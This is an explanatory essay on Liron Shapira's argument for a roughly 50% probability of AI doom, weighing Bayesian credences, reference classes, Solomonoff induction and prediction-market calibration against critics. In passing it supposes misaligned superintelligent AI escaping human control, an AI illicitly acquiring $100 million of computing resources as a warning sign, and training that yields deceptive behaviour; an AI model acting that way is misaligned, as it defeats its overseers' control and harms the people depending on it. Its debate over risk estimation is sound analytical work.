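# Liron Shapira's case for putting a probability on AI doom

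## What does Shapira mean by P(doom), and why put a number on it?

P(doom) is a person's probability that advanced artificial intelligence will kill or permanently ruin humanity. People quote it as a percentage, usually with a deadline. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The post drew so much attention that Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream".

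Liron Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, started the YouTube show and podcast *Doom Debates* in 2024. Its stated mission is to lower P(doom) through public argument. In a February 2026 talk, Shapira said he finds the best-informed guests he can, asks why their P(doom) is not at least 50%, as his is, and tries to change their minds. His biggest influence is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on reasoning and AI gave rise to the online community LessWrong. In *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, Shapira recalls finding the essays in 2007, at age 20, and later sitting beside Yudkowsky once a week to keep him writing. In *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments* (2025), Shapira says he agrees with 95% of what Yudkowsky writes.

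### What counts as doom

Shapira defines doom more broadly than extinction. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, when the podcaster Peter Clarke asked him for a definition in mid-2026, he said it was the permanent loss of more than 99% of all future value. He then offered what he thought might be a cleaner test, that the future will hold less value than the present. These definitions differ much more than he suggested. He also said that a naive projection of economic history points to a future a quadrillion times more valuable than today, so a world could lose 99% of that value and still be ten trillion times better than the present. The comparison with the present is surely closer to what he has in mind, since he mostly talks about everybody dying. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, he told another guest, the streamer Destiny, that doom was "a variable definition", roughly the permanent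 extinguishing of humanity's future.

*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) uses "doom" in the narrower sense, to mean only human extinction. Shapira's definition includes extinction and other outcomes, so his figure should be higher than an extinction-only figure from someone with the same beliefs. Shendruk also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as a forecast for 2030, and the earlier deadline would make the claim far more alarming.

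### Probability with and without data

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, uses an urn to illustrate statistical probability, the kind that people estimate by counting outcomes. If the urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing a white ball is 40%, which anyone can test by drawing a hundred balls and counting the white ones.

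Shapira's P(doom) is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a person expects something, given what that person knows. It isn't a measured frequency, because nobody can sample many futures and count how many end in doom. Shapira calls himself a Bayesian, meaning that he thinks people can put such numbers on events like wars and elections. Traders do this in prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens can be read as a probability. Critics answer that extinction, unlike elections, has no set of similar past cases to start from.

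A probability estimate tells you how likely an outcome is thought to be, but not how much knowledge the estimate is based on. Astral Codex Ten asks for the chance of heads with a fair coin, then with a coin biased in an unknown direction, then with an unknown process whose two outcomes a stranger has labeled heads and tails. The answer is 50% each time. A P(doom) of 50% could therefore express complete ignorance, but Shapira does not intend it that way. Astral Codex Ten also points out that hardly anyone is that ignorant about AI doom, because people know that most technologies do not destroy the world. Someone who starts from that fact will begin with a low probability and need reasons specific to AI to raise it to 50%.

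Shapira bases his probability on three claims, which he defended before an audience in June 2026. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, he argues that AI far beyond human ability is coming soon, that its makers will fail to align the first such systems with human wishes, and that even aligned systems would end up in a lethal competition. He conceded to Clarke that he has some doubt about the competition, and said that most of his probability comes from the possibility that the first superintelligent systems won't care what humanity wants.

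Bayesian updating is the rule for revising credences. When evidence comes in, you raise the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it well and lower the probability of those that predicted it badly. Expected value is the rule for acting on credences. For each action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then pick the action with the highest total. A ticket with a 20% chance of paying $100 has an expected value of $20, so it is worth buying at $15 but not at $25.

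### Fifty percent, or ten to ninety

In December 2023, some months before he started Doom Debates, Shapira gave the podcaster Theo Jaffee an interview that he later republished as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?* He said his P(doom) was 50% by 2040, but called this a ballpark figure that could also be given as "10 to 90". His estimate for 2060 was 60%, perhaps 70%. He would not commit to a figure for later dates, because the world's survival to 2060 would be evidence that his assumptions were wrong.

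Shapira's P(doom) has barely changed. In July 2024, in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, he put it "on the order of 50%", while Hanson, an economist, put it below 1%. A year later Shapira still gave 50% by 2040. By mid-2026 he had moved the date later, telling Clarke 50% by 2050. A straight line through his 2023 figures gives 55 to 60% for 2050, so his estimate has fallen by five or ten points, a small change for an estimate this rough.

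He also told Clarke that there was a 40% chance of AI becoming an unstoppable force by the early 2030s, with doom as the result. Most of Shapira's 50% chance of doom by 2050 therefore falls within the next several years, leaving only ten percentage points for the rest of the period. On those figures, if the world gets through the early 2030s safely (a 60% chance), the chance of doom by 2050 is about one in six (0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17).

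Shapira gives his P(doom) as both 50% and "10 to 90". He compared the range to the spread of results in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model many times with different random inputs. His inputs are mental models of the future. In one, the world coordinates to stop dangerous AI. In another, developers accelerate as hard as they can and AI "fooms", meaning that it improves itself so fast that nobody can keep up. If, hypothetically, someone thought these two futures equally likely and put the chance of doom at 10% in the first and 90% in the second, the overall probability would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 50%.

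A forecaster would use the single figure in an expected-value calculation today. The range shows how far that figure would move if the forecaster learned which future was coming. A binding treaty, for example, would move this imaginary forecaster from 50% most of the way to 10%. Somebody who thought the chance of doom was 50% under any policy would give the same single figure, but would have no reason to care about treaties.

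### The argument from 0.01% upward

Jaffee put to Shapira a jibe by the physicist David Deutsch, that the way to get a P(doom) is to pick a number between zero and one, not too close to either end. Shapira's defense has four steps:

1. Choices under uncertainty need a weight for each outcome, so anyone who must act needs a single probability.
2. A P(doom) of 0.01% is plainly too low, because a listener can imagine too many plausible routes to disaster.
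3. A P(doom) of 53.25% is plainly too exact.
4. Somewhere between the absurdly low and the absurdly exact lies a rough figure that a person can defend.

The claim about choices is partly right. A government that declines to pay for a precaution is acting as if the danger were small, even if no official has written down a number. But many choices don't require a single figure. For example, a safety measure that costs 1 unit and would save 50 if doom were otherwise coming is worth buying whenever P(doom) is above 2%. People at 10%, 50% and 90% would all buy it, without having to settle who is right. The exact figure matters only when the break-even point falls within the range of people's estimates, as it might for a measure that requires a much larger sacrifice, such as giving up advanced AI for decades.

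Shapira partly admits this. He told Jaffee that he did not want to "nitpick 10 versus 50" with people who already put the risk at 10 percent. His personal choices also suggest it. He told Clarke that he spends somewhat more than he otherwise would, but still saves for retirement, would have children on the same timetable, and finds it hard to think of much else to change. Harford illustrates a further limit with a story about strategic planners at a mainframe computer company. They carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not consider whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a correct forecast would not have helped them decide what to build.

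The claim that 0.01% is plainly too low persuades only listeners who already find the scenario plausible. Shapira asks whether there isn't at least a 0.01% chance that foom is real, expecting a yes, but he does not always get one. He recalls that the policy analyst Dean Ball gave a figure of about 0.01% on the show. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?*, a debate of November 2024, Shapira asked the podcaster Vaden Masrani whether the chance of humanity's collapse within a century, from any cause, was above one in a million. Masrani, who had already put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture, replied that numbers were meaningless here. Shapira then compared humanity's situation to walking on a rickety bridge, with a chance of collapse he felt was "beyond 5 percent". Masrani felt the bridge was solid, so a comparison with 0.01% would not have persuaded him.

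The argument is more persuasive, though, to a listener who grants the scenario some credit. If such a listener gives each of three steps to disaster only a 10% chance, given that the earlier steps have happened, the probability of disaster is 0.1%, ten times the figure Shapira attacks.

The objection to 53.25% is that it is too precise, which is no reason to favor 50% over 5%, since both are round numbers. Ruling out 0.01% still leaves everything from about 1% to 99%, and the argument gives no reason to prefer the middle of that range. Shapira gave Clarke an extra reason, that he uses 50% to express how overconfident he finds the people at 0.01%. That is a poor way to choose a probability. A P(doom) of 3% is already 300 times as high as 0.01%, yet he rejects 3% as well, while accepting any double-digit figure, including the 12% he attributes to Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency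 network Ethereum. Only his views about AI itself can justify preferring 12% to 3%, or 50% to 12%. The four steps support only the conclusion that a rough, non-negligible figure is respectable, which is enough for most of what Shapira wants from his guests.

### Why not 99.5%?

Shapira's figure looks oddly low for someone who accepts nearly all of Yudkowsky's argument, since Jaffee cited Yudkowsky's own P(doom) as 99.5%. Shapira answered by distinguishing an on-model probability from an off-model one. The on-model probability is the chance of doom if Yudkowsky's theory of intelligent machines is correct. Shapira sees little hope in that case, and he compared AI developers to people launching the first rocket ever built and expecting it to reach orbit. The off-model part allows for the theory being wrong in some way that its supporters cannot see.

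Shapira thought that Yudkowsky would concede a 1 or 2% chance of being completely clueless. But a 2% chance that the theory is wrong and AI is harmless only lowers 99.5% to 97.5%, still far above 50%. To reach 50% this way, Shapira has to give the theory about an even chance of being wrong. Yet he told Jaffee that he pretty much accepts the whole core argument, that Yudkowsky understands the relevant theory far better than he does, and that he expects to move toward Yudkowsky's view more often than away from it.

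This last remark is hard to reconcile with Bayesian updating, as Shapira seemed to notice. A Bayesian who expects future evidence to raise a credence on average should raise it now. The remark is coherent only if the less likely moves in the other direction are larger. For example, someone at 50% could expect to rise to 60% with probability 0.8 and drop to 10% with probability 0.2, which averages to 50%. Shapira did not claim that his expectations balanced in this way. He said that he was not comfortable making the full update.

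There is no agreed method for setting the size of such an allowance, and it can outweigh the rest of the estimate. Liam Robins, who debated Shapira at a forecasting conference, reached 37.5% by direct reasoning, then cut it to 3.38% to allow for bias and errors in his model. A year later, in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he had raised his estimate fivefold. The same reasoning also gives Shapira a stronger argument against a P(doom) of 0.01% than appealing to what is obvious. Someone who gives that estimate but admits a 2% chance of having misunderstood the problem, and who would say 50% in that case, is committed to a P(doom) of at least 1%.

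### What eighty years without nuclear war are worth

Jaffee also suggested that intuitions about doom may run too high, since people might have put the yearly risk of nuclear doom at 1 to 5%, yet humanity has survived about eighty years with the bomb. Shapira replied with a calculation. At 1% a year, the chance of surviving eighty years is 0.99^80, or about 45% (he said 44%). Survival was roughly as likely as winning a coin flip, so he saw no reason to drop the 1% estimate.

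Bayes' theorem, the formula behind Bayesian updating, shows how far he is right. It needs a rival hypothesis, so let the rival be a risk of 0.01% a year, under which the chance of eighty years' survival is about 99%. Suppose that somebody starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each. The new probability of the 1% hypothesis is its share of the total:

(0.5 × 0.45) / (0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.31

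Survival lowers the probability of the 1% hypothesis from 50% to about 31%, which is far from refuting it. At Jaffee's upper figure of 5% a year, humanity would have had less than a 2% chance of lasting eighty years, and the same calculation lowers the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to below 2%. Shapira addressed only the lower end of Jaffee's range.

Besides survival, Shapira pointed to near misses as evidence, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be false. If close calls are more likely in a world with a 1% yearly risk than in one with 0.01%, they push the probability back up, though there is no agreed figure for how much.

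His other nuclear numbers are less consistent. Earlier in the interview he put the risk for the rest of the century at 15%, maybe 20%, but a risk of 1% a year, compounded to 2100, comes to more than half. He suggested that the risks of different years may be correlated. Correlation can lower the total, but it also makes survival stronger evidence that the risk is low. If there were a one-in-ten chance that the world is very dangerous, with a 10% risk every year, and otherwise no risk, the first year's risk would be 1% and the risk over a century only about 10%. But the dangerous world would have only about a 1 in 4,600 chance of getting through eighty years without nuclear war, so eighty such years would all but rule it out. Shapira also called AI doom 10 to 100 times as probable as nuclear doom, which cannot be true of the totals for the century, since ten times 15% is 150%.

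The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose no AI has escaped human control by the mid-2030s. Shapira's figure of 40% by the early 2030s implied a 60% chance of that outcome, while a forecast of 0.01% implied a chance of almost 100%. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should then give Shapira's a probability of about 37.5%, down from 50%.

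## Can an event with no precedent have a probability?

Bayes' theorem can revise a P(doom), but someone has to supply the starting number. Many critics say nobody can do this for AI extinction because there is nothing to base the number on. Shapira encountered two strong versions of this objection in 2024. In July, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such estimates are too poorly grounded to guide governments. In November, Masrani and his podcast co-host, Ben Chugg, refused to give him any number.

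### Past cases, theories and guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would believe them without seeing the evidence. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic:

- An inductive estimate rests on past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class.
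- A deductive estimate rests on a theory. Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel.
- A subjective estimate rests on the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers".

People accept numbers for the risk of an asteroid destroying a civilization, though nobody has seen it happen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, which show how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises. Extending the pattern gives the frequency of impacts too large for anyone to have seen. For example, if each tenfold rise in energy made impacts five times rarer, an impact 100,000 times as powerful as a yearly one would happen about once in 3,125 years. Scientists can use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate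 how much energy would raise enough dust to ruin the world's agriculture.

The lack of a precedent is only part of the problem. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find neither a useful reference class nor a reliable theory. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Some researchers estimate the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but this doesn't show whether people would lose control of it either. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and trained forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Afterwards, a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more for extinction from AI by 2100, while a quarter of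 the forecasters gave at most a hundredth of that figure.

Shapira replied in Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode about an interview Kapoor gave on the essay. He called the argument "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" and recommended the Astral Codex Ten essay on probabilities without data. That charge does not fit what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, because they say they largely agree with the Astral Codex Ten essay. They describe their objection as empirical, because they think forecasts of AI extinction are unreliable now, though in theory this could change. Three months later, Shapira was still describing Kapoor's view as a rule against using probabilities without a good statistical data set, though Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contains no such rule.

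A better reply starts from Narayanan and Kapoor's concession that no reference class is ever clearly the correct one, and that even for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20%. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that this problem affects every kind of probability, including credences. Before estimating the chance of human extinction from AI, you have to decide whether it is a case of new technology going wrong, of catastrophe for a species, or of a transition in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different number. The Cosmos Institute treats this as a reason to reject P(doom), but the same problem affects car insurance, so it can't be a reason to reject numbers altogether. Forecasters should instead say how much their estimate changes with the description, which for AI may be a hundredfold or more.

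That is still a serious problem for a government. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic exercise or as a help with private decisions. They argue that a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not a justification. This is a reasonable political principle, but they don't hold themselves to it. Their claim that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction is a probability judgment about the same unprecedented event, in words instead of figures. As a reader pointed out under the essay, uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them.

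This criticism does not undermine their practical advice, which is to favor policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader sensibly added that the policies should also work if the risk is high.

### Reasons without numbers

Masrani and Chugg know the mathematics of probability well. Masrani did a doctorate in a Bayesian machine-learning lab, and Chugg was working on one in statistics and machine learning. In *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* they accepted the use of probability in those fields but objected to using it for beliefs about the distant future. Chugg said any P(doom) he gave would vary wildly from day to day, and that he would be unwilling to defend it or bet on it.

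Chugg asked Shapira to imagine putting the chance of nuclear annihilation within fifty years at 1 in 10, and then meeting the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who puts it at 1 in 50. They would ask for each other's reasons and argue about weapons and incentives, and one might change the other's mind. Chugg thinks putting a new number on the result would add nothing. He is right that a number can't replace the reasons, but in his own example the two men start arguing because they see that their estimates differ by a factor of five. If both had only called nuclear war "a real danger", they might not have noticed that they disagreed.

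Shapira tried to show that his guests already grade such dangers. Masrani had called humanity's bridge solid, but he admitted he would not have said so on the worst evening of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Shapira then proposed translating the words people use on such occasions into numbers, so that "too close for comfort" might mean 1% to 20%. Masrani said he wanted to cut out exactly that step. He was happy to grade the strength of a belief, even on a ten-point scale, as long as nobody called the grade a probability.

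His answer about the missile crisis shows that his confidence comes in degrees and responds to events, as a credence does, but not that those degrees follow the rules of probability. Similarly, a patient whose pain rating falls from eight to four isn't necessarily in half as much pain.

Masrani cares about the word "probability" because of how the philosopher Toby Ord uses it. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. He lists these figures beside odds for volcanoes and asteroids, which scientists can base on counts of past events. Masrani considers the two kinds of figure to be different quantities with the same name, and he says that comparing them lends the authority of mathematics to a guess.

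Shapira answered with his own comparison, putting the chance of a huge asteroid impact in the next century below one in a million and saying that nuclear war was surely more than ten times as likely. His guests asked what ideal he was trying to approximate, and never said whether they agreed. The comparison is hard to reject, because someone who rejects it and puts the asteroid risk at one in a million must put nuclear war at no more than 1 in 100,000, and Chugg had already said that nuclear war worried him. An estimate based on a hunch can therefore be worth comparing with one based on a count, at least when the two are very far apart.

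Ord's comparison is less secure. Masrani recalled the volcano figure as about one in a million, but Ord gives roughly 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes. Even if Ord's figure for AI were a hundred times too high, AI would still be ten times as great a threat. But someone with a P(doom) of 0.01% would rate the two threats as equal. The comparison makes sense, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts the AI figure.

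Masrani accepts that belief comes in degrees, so his remaining disagreement with Shapira is over how people may use those degrees. Shapira wants to compare them with counted frequencies and multiply them by what is at stake, and Masrani rejects both uses. The lowest step on Masrani's ten-point scale has to cover everything from zero to about 10%, so it would include both the asteroid and Robin Hanson's P(doom) of under 1%. The scale therefore couldn't help someone decide on a precaution that is worth paying for at 2% but not at one in a million.

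#### What a bet reveals

Shapira also tried to infer probabilities from his guests' choices. He offered them $1,000 to $10 on the coming presidential election between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and let them pick either side. Chugg said he would take the bet. Someone who risks $10 to win $1,000 breaks even at a probability of 10/1,010, or about 1%, so this showed only that Chugg gave his side a better chance than that. But Chugg then conceded that if Shapira kept lowering the $1,000, the bet would at some point stop being worth taking. That point gives a closer estimate of his credence, though any dislike of risk would also affect it. Chugg was willing to let Shapira call this an expected value, provided that nobody confused it with one calculated from data.

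Masrani was less accommodating. He argued that calculating an expected value without data means multiplying made-up probabilities by made-up values, so people might as well make up the final answer. When he called the election a "knife edge", Shapira pointed out that this sounded a lot like 50%. Masrani replied that he was relying on polls, which are data.

AI doom has no polls of that kind, and nobody could collect on a winning bet that it will happen, so Shapira suggested a loan instead. His guests would give him $1,000 now, and in twenty years he would repay double, plus interest. He thought there was about a 50% chance that the world would have ended by then, and doubling the repayment exactly offsets an even chance of never having to make it. A credence about an unprecedented event can thus determine which deals a person will accept, whether or not the credence is well founded.

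#### Popper, Deutsch and bold theories

Masrani took another argument from Karl Popper, who held that good scientific theories are improbable. A theory with more content can be wrong in more ways. "Today is Monday and it is raining" can't be more probable than "today is Monday". Einstein's theory covers everything that Newton's does and more, so on this account it is less probable. A tautology has a probability of 1 but gives no information about the world. Masrani concluded that Bayesians, by seeking high probabilities, pursue the opposite of what science aims for.

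Popper's point about conjunctions is correct, but Bayesians want accurate probabilities, not high ones. Shapira didn't say this and instead tested the idea on the Greek sun god Helios. He suggested that a believer could add content to the Helios theory by giving the god golden sandals and a friendship with Zeus. Chugg replied that such details predict nothing, while the modern theory of the solar system also accounts for the seasons. Comparing what theories explain is a good way to choose between them, but P(doom) is the probability of an outcome that could happen under many theories. Popper's point does count against any single detailed story of an AI takeover, but including a second, different story can only raise the total probability.

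Chugg described the disagreement more fairly when he said that Bayesians want the most accurate beliefs their current information allows, while Popperians want to get more information. Shapira had described a drunk party guest who flips a coin ten times, gets an ordinary-looking mixture of heads and tails, and claims that the coin always produces that exact sequence. Masrani's first response was to flip the coin again. With AI doom, the equivalent test could kill everyone, so people have to decide what to do before they see the result. The Cosmos Institute proposes that researchers test smaller claims, such as whether a particular kind of training produces deceptive behavior. Such tests are useful, but somebody must still judge what the results imply about catastrophe.

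David Deutsch, who has done much to popularize Popper, has a more radical objection. The future depends on knowledge nobody has created yet, so in his view nobody can foresee the possible outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. If this rules out forecasts of doom, it also rules out forecasts of safety, including Masrani's.

### The ideal reasoner

Chugg asked Shapira whether the world itself contains a probability of nuclear war that people are trying to discover. Shapira said no, because probability describes the ignorance of whoever is making the model, and the universe may as well be deterministic. Both guests agreed. This answers the complaint that there is no true P(doom) in the world to find, but leaves another, that a P(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind. The Cosmos Institute argues that figures of 95% and 50% can each be consistent, and that no observation could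 settle which is right.

That last claim is too strong, since survival past the deadline would favor the second figure by ten to one (a 50% chance of survival against 5%). But that evidence would arrive too late to help anyone decide what to do, so Shapira needs a reason to think one credence can be better than another today.

His answer is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. In outline, it works like this:

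1. Treat every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data that the world will produce.
2. Give each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of 100 bits then starts with 1,024 times the weight of one of 110 bits.
3. Throw out the programs whose output conflicts with the data so far.
4. Predict the next piece of data by letting the remaining programs vote according to their weights.

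No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will ever produce an answer. The method still explains why nobody should believe the drunk guest. His theory predicted the ten flips with certainty, while a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. But specifying one of the 1,024 possible sequences takes ten extra bits, which cuts the theory's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. The two effects cancel, so the flips don't change the odds, which depend on how common such trick coins are. Shapira put the chance of a trick at about 3%. Chugg observed that Shapira had given some reasons and then a number, whereas he and Masrani would just give the reasons.

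Chugg doubted anybody really thinks this way. Engineers designing a satellite use general relativity, even though they know it fails at subatomic scales, and they don't average it with its rivals. Shapira admitted that he doesn't run the Bayesian algorithm in his head, and that he opens his refrigerator by muscle memory. He claimed only that any method of prediction that works must have an underlying Bayesian structure. He compared Solomonoff induction to a chess program that examines every possible line of play. Such a program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run, but it defines the goal.

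Chess players can test their approximations by playing games, but nobody can check how close Shapira's 50% comes to Solomonoff's answer. Hanson could claim the same ideal in support of his own much lower figure. Masrani complained that Bayesians can always explain an event in their own terms after the fact, even the discovery of the double helix. In the case of doom, they can also give a Bayesian argument beforehand for almost any probability.

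#### Who has to accept the rules?

Masrani also denied that everyone must follow the ideal. He said that the case for it depends on Cox's theorem, which makes three assumptions: a single number can express how plausible each claim is, the number for a combined claim depends in a regular way on the numbers for its parts, and different routes to the same conclusion must give the same number. If these assumptions hold, the numbers must follow the rules of probability, apart from a possible change of scale. Masrani doesn't accept what he calls the "credence assumption", so he doesn't consider himself bound by the conclusion.

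Logically, he can do that. But someone who grades beliefs from one to ten has already partly met the first condition. Cox's proof doesn't apply to him because it needs much finer gradations than his scale has. With a scale that coarse, he also can't distinguish a 5% risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

Another argument for the rules of probability doesn't use Cox's theorem. Someone willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, can be sold both tickets and will lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Anyone can escape this argument by refusing to bet, but people who make decisions about AI can't avoid taking risks in one direction or another.

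#### Two flawless reasoners

The LessWrong essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* accepts the Bayesian ideal but concludes that P(doom) has no single correct value. The length of a program depends on the programming language. A theory that predicts doom may be short in a language with built-in terms for AI misalignment, but in a language designed to describe stable institutions, a theory that predicts safety may be shorter. Translating between the two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, so enough evidence of the right kind would outweigh the choice of language. The essay argues that we lack such evidence because both theories fit everything that has happened so far.

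A simple example shows how much this could matter. Say that one theory gives doom a 90% chance and the other gives it 1%, and that each is ten bits shorter in its own favored language. A reasoner using the first language gets

(1,024 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.01) / 1,025 ≈ 89.9%.

A reasoner using the second language swaps the weights and gets about 1.1%. Both have the same evidence, and neither has made a mistake.

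A commenter objected that the inhabitants of a planet never struck by a meteor could still work out what a Moon-sized one would do to them. The essay's author agreed, because the inhabitants would understand the physics, but replied that with AI the mechanism itself is in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor make a very similar exception for asteroids. The commenter also argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics give an ideal reasoner plenty of evidence. This objection is stronger, because the essay's conclusion depends on the rival theories making the same predictions about everything short of catastrophe, and real theories of AI need not do so.

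The essay's remedy relies on finding such differences. It proposes that rivals agree in advance on a warning sign and what it would mean, and suggests an AI system that illicitly acquires $100 million worth of computing resources by itself. If one theory gave that a 20% chance by a certain date and the other gave it 1%, seeing it happen would shift the odds toward the first theory by a factor of 20. Three independent observations that each favored the same theory this strongly would shift the odds by a factor of 8,000, more than enough to overcome the ten-bit advantage in the example.

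The essay also argues that if doom means the permanent loss of humanity's potential, no finite stretch of history can prove that it has happened, since a recovery might always come later. This is a problem for Shapira's broad definition, which also requires the loss to be permanent. A forecast of human extinction by 2050 avoids the problem, because humans will either be extinct by then or not.

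## Does the record of forecasting support numbers about extinction?

Shapira's main evidence that people can usefully estimate the probability of one-off events is prediction markets. Traders price invasions, resignations and elections, usually without a set of past cases to count, and the prices turn out to be reliable. He argues that because this way of thinking works on those questions, it deserves some trust when he applies it to extinction.

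### Calibration and the Brier score

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. But calibration alone doesn't take much skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

Forecasters also get a better Brier score if they can tell wet days from dry ones. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it rained, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The person who always says 30% averages 0.21, while someone who said 90% before every wet day and 10% before every dry one would average 0.01.

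Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If only one in ten events on a list happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time gets a score of 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events.

### What the markets' record covers

In his debate with Masrani and Chugg, Shapira relied mostly on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He said that events priced at 70% had happened about 68% of the time, a figure he took from a graph of the site's own trades. Manifold's *Calibration* explains that every hour the site samples 2% of past trades on settled yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders, groups the trades by price, and counts how many questions ended in "yes". The site reports a sample of 90,000 trades and an overall Brier score of 0.174.

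Outsiders broadly agree about the calibration. The developer wasabipesto, who collected data from Manifold and three other forecasting sites, found prediction markets "pretty well calibrated". Even the critical essay *Manifold Markets isn't very good* says Manifold's calibration is good by human standards, though it finds a bias toward predicting things that don't happen. Shapira's own example, in which events given a 70% chance happened 68% of the time, shows a slight bias in the same direction.

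Forecasts don't seem to need trading to be accurate. On Metaculus, people submit probabilities instead of buying contracts. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both sites and found a Brier score of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold (lower is better). The analyst worked for Metaculus and didn't choose the questions at random, so the ranking is less certain than the finding that both sites did far better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%.

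The sample of 90,000 is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because a busy question contributes many trades that all turn out right or wrong together. Markets with little trading also forecast much less accurately. According to *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, they did only mildly better than someone who knew just how often questions end in "yes".

Masrani's main objection was to how far ahead Shapira was forecasting. He recalled an analysis that found good calibration only for questions less than five years away, or perhaps less than one. He also cited Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research made forecasting tournaments famous, as calling predictions beyond ten years a fool's errand. Shapira considered this a huge concession because it meant people could put sound numbers on events like the invasion of Ukraine a few months ahead. He was right that this defeats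 any general claim that probabilities are meaningless without a data set. But his P(doom) runs to 2050, far beyond the period Masrani conceded.

Chugg cited two bad misses by superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They had given Russia's invasion of Ukraine a 15% chance, and had given the United States a 3% chance of passing 100,000 Covid cases by March 2020. Shapira replied that a 15% forecast should be judged together with all other 15% forecasts, about 15% of which should come true. He is right, because two memorable failures are not a fair sample.

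Chugg argued more convincingly that a market's price can be a figure none of its traders believes. If half the traders think an event has a 25% chance and the other half think 75%, the price may settle near 50%. Shapira agreed that no single Manifold user matched the market's calibration. The record therefore supports pooling many people's estimates, but Shapira's P(doom) is one person's estimate.

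### Accuracy or calibration

Chugg said that superforecasters typically score about 0.20, which he equated with being right 60 to 65% of the time. He considered this a poor result for serious forecasters and a sign that they were reaching the limits of what anyone can know.

His conversion is too pessimistic for the simplest case. A calibrated forecaster who gives every favored outcome the same probability p has an expected score of

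p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

A calibrated forecaster who is equally confident on every question scores 0.24 at 60% accuracy and about 0.23 at 65%, and reaches 0.20 only at about 72%. Chugg's figures are possible if confidence varies. A calibrated forecaster who is certain of the answer to a fifth of the questions, and has no idea about the rest, also scores 0.20 (0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25) but gets only 60% of all the questions right. A calibrated forecaster who scores 0.20 can therefore have any accuracy from 60% to about 72%.

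The difference matters because Chugg went on to concede that successful betting was the biggest challenge to the Popperian view, and that his claims would be in trouble if superforecasters' accuracy rose to 70%, 75% or 80%. By his own figure of 0.20, some of them may already have reached 70%.

Shapira objected that accuracy was an unfair test, because even a perfect reasoner would fail if given a hundred problems in chaotic physics. Chugg replied that this was his point, since the future is chaotic too and nobody should pretend to have probabilities for it. But a fair coin is also unpredictable, and 50% is still the right probability for heads. The better test of stated probabilities is calibration, which checks whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration can't show that a forecaster knows anything, because someone who says "30%" every morning will be well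 calibrated if the event happens on 30% of days.

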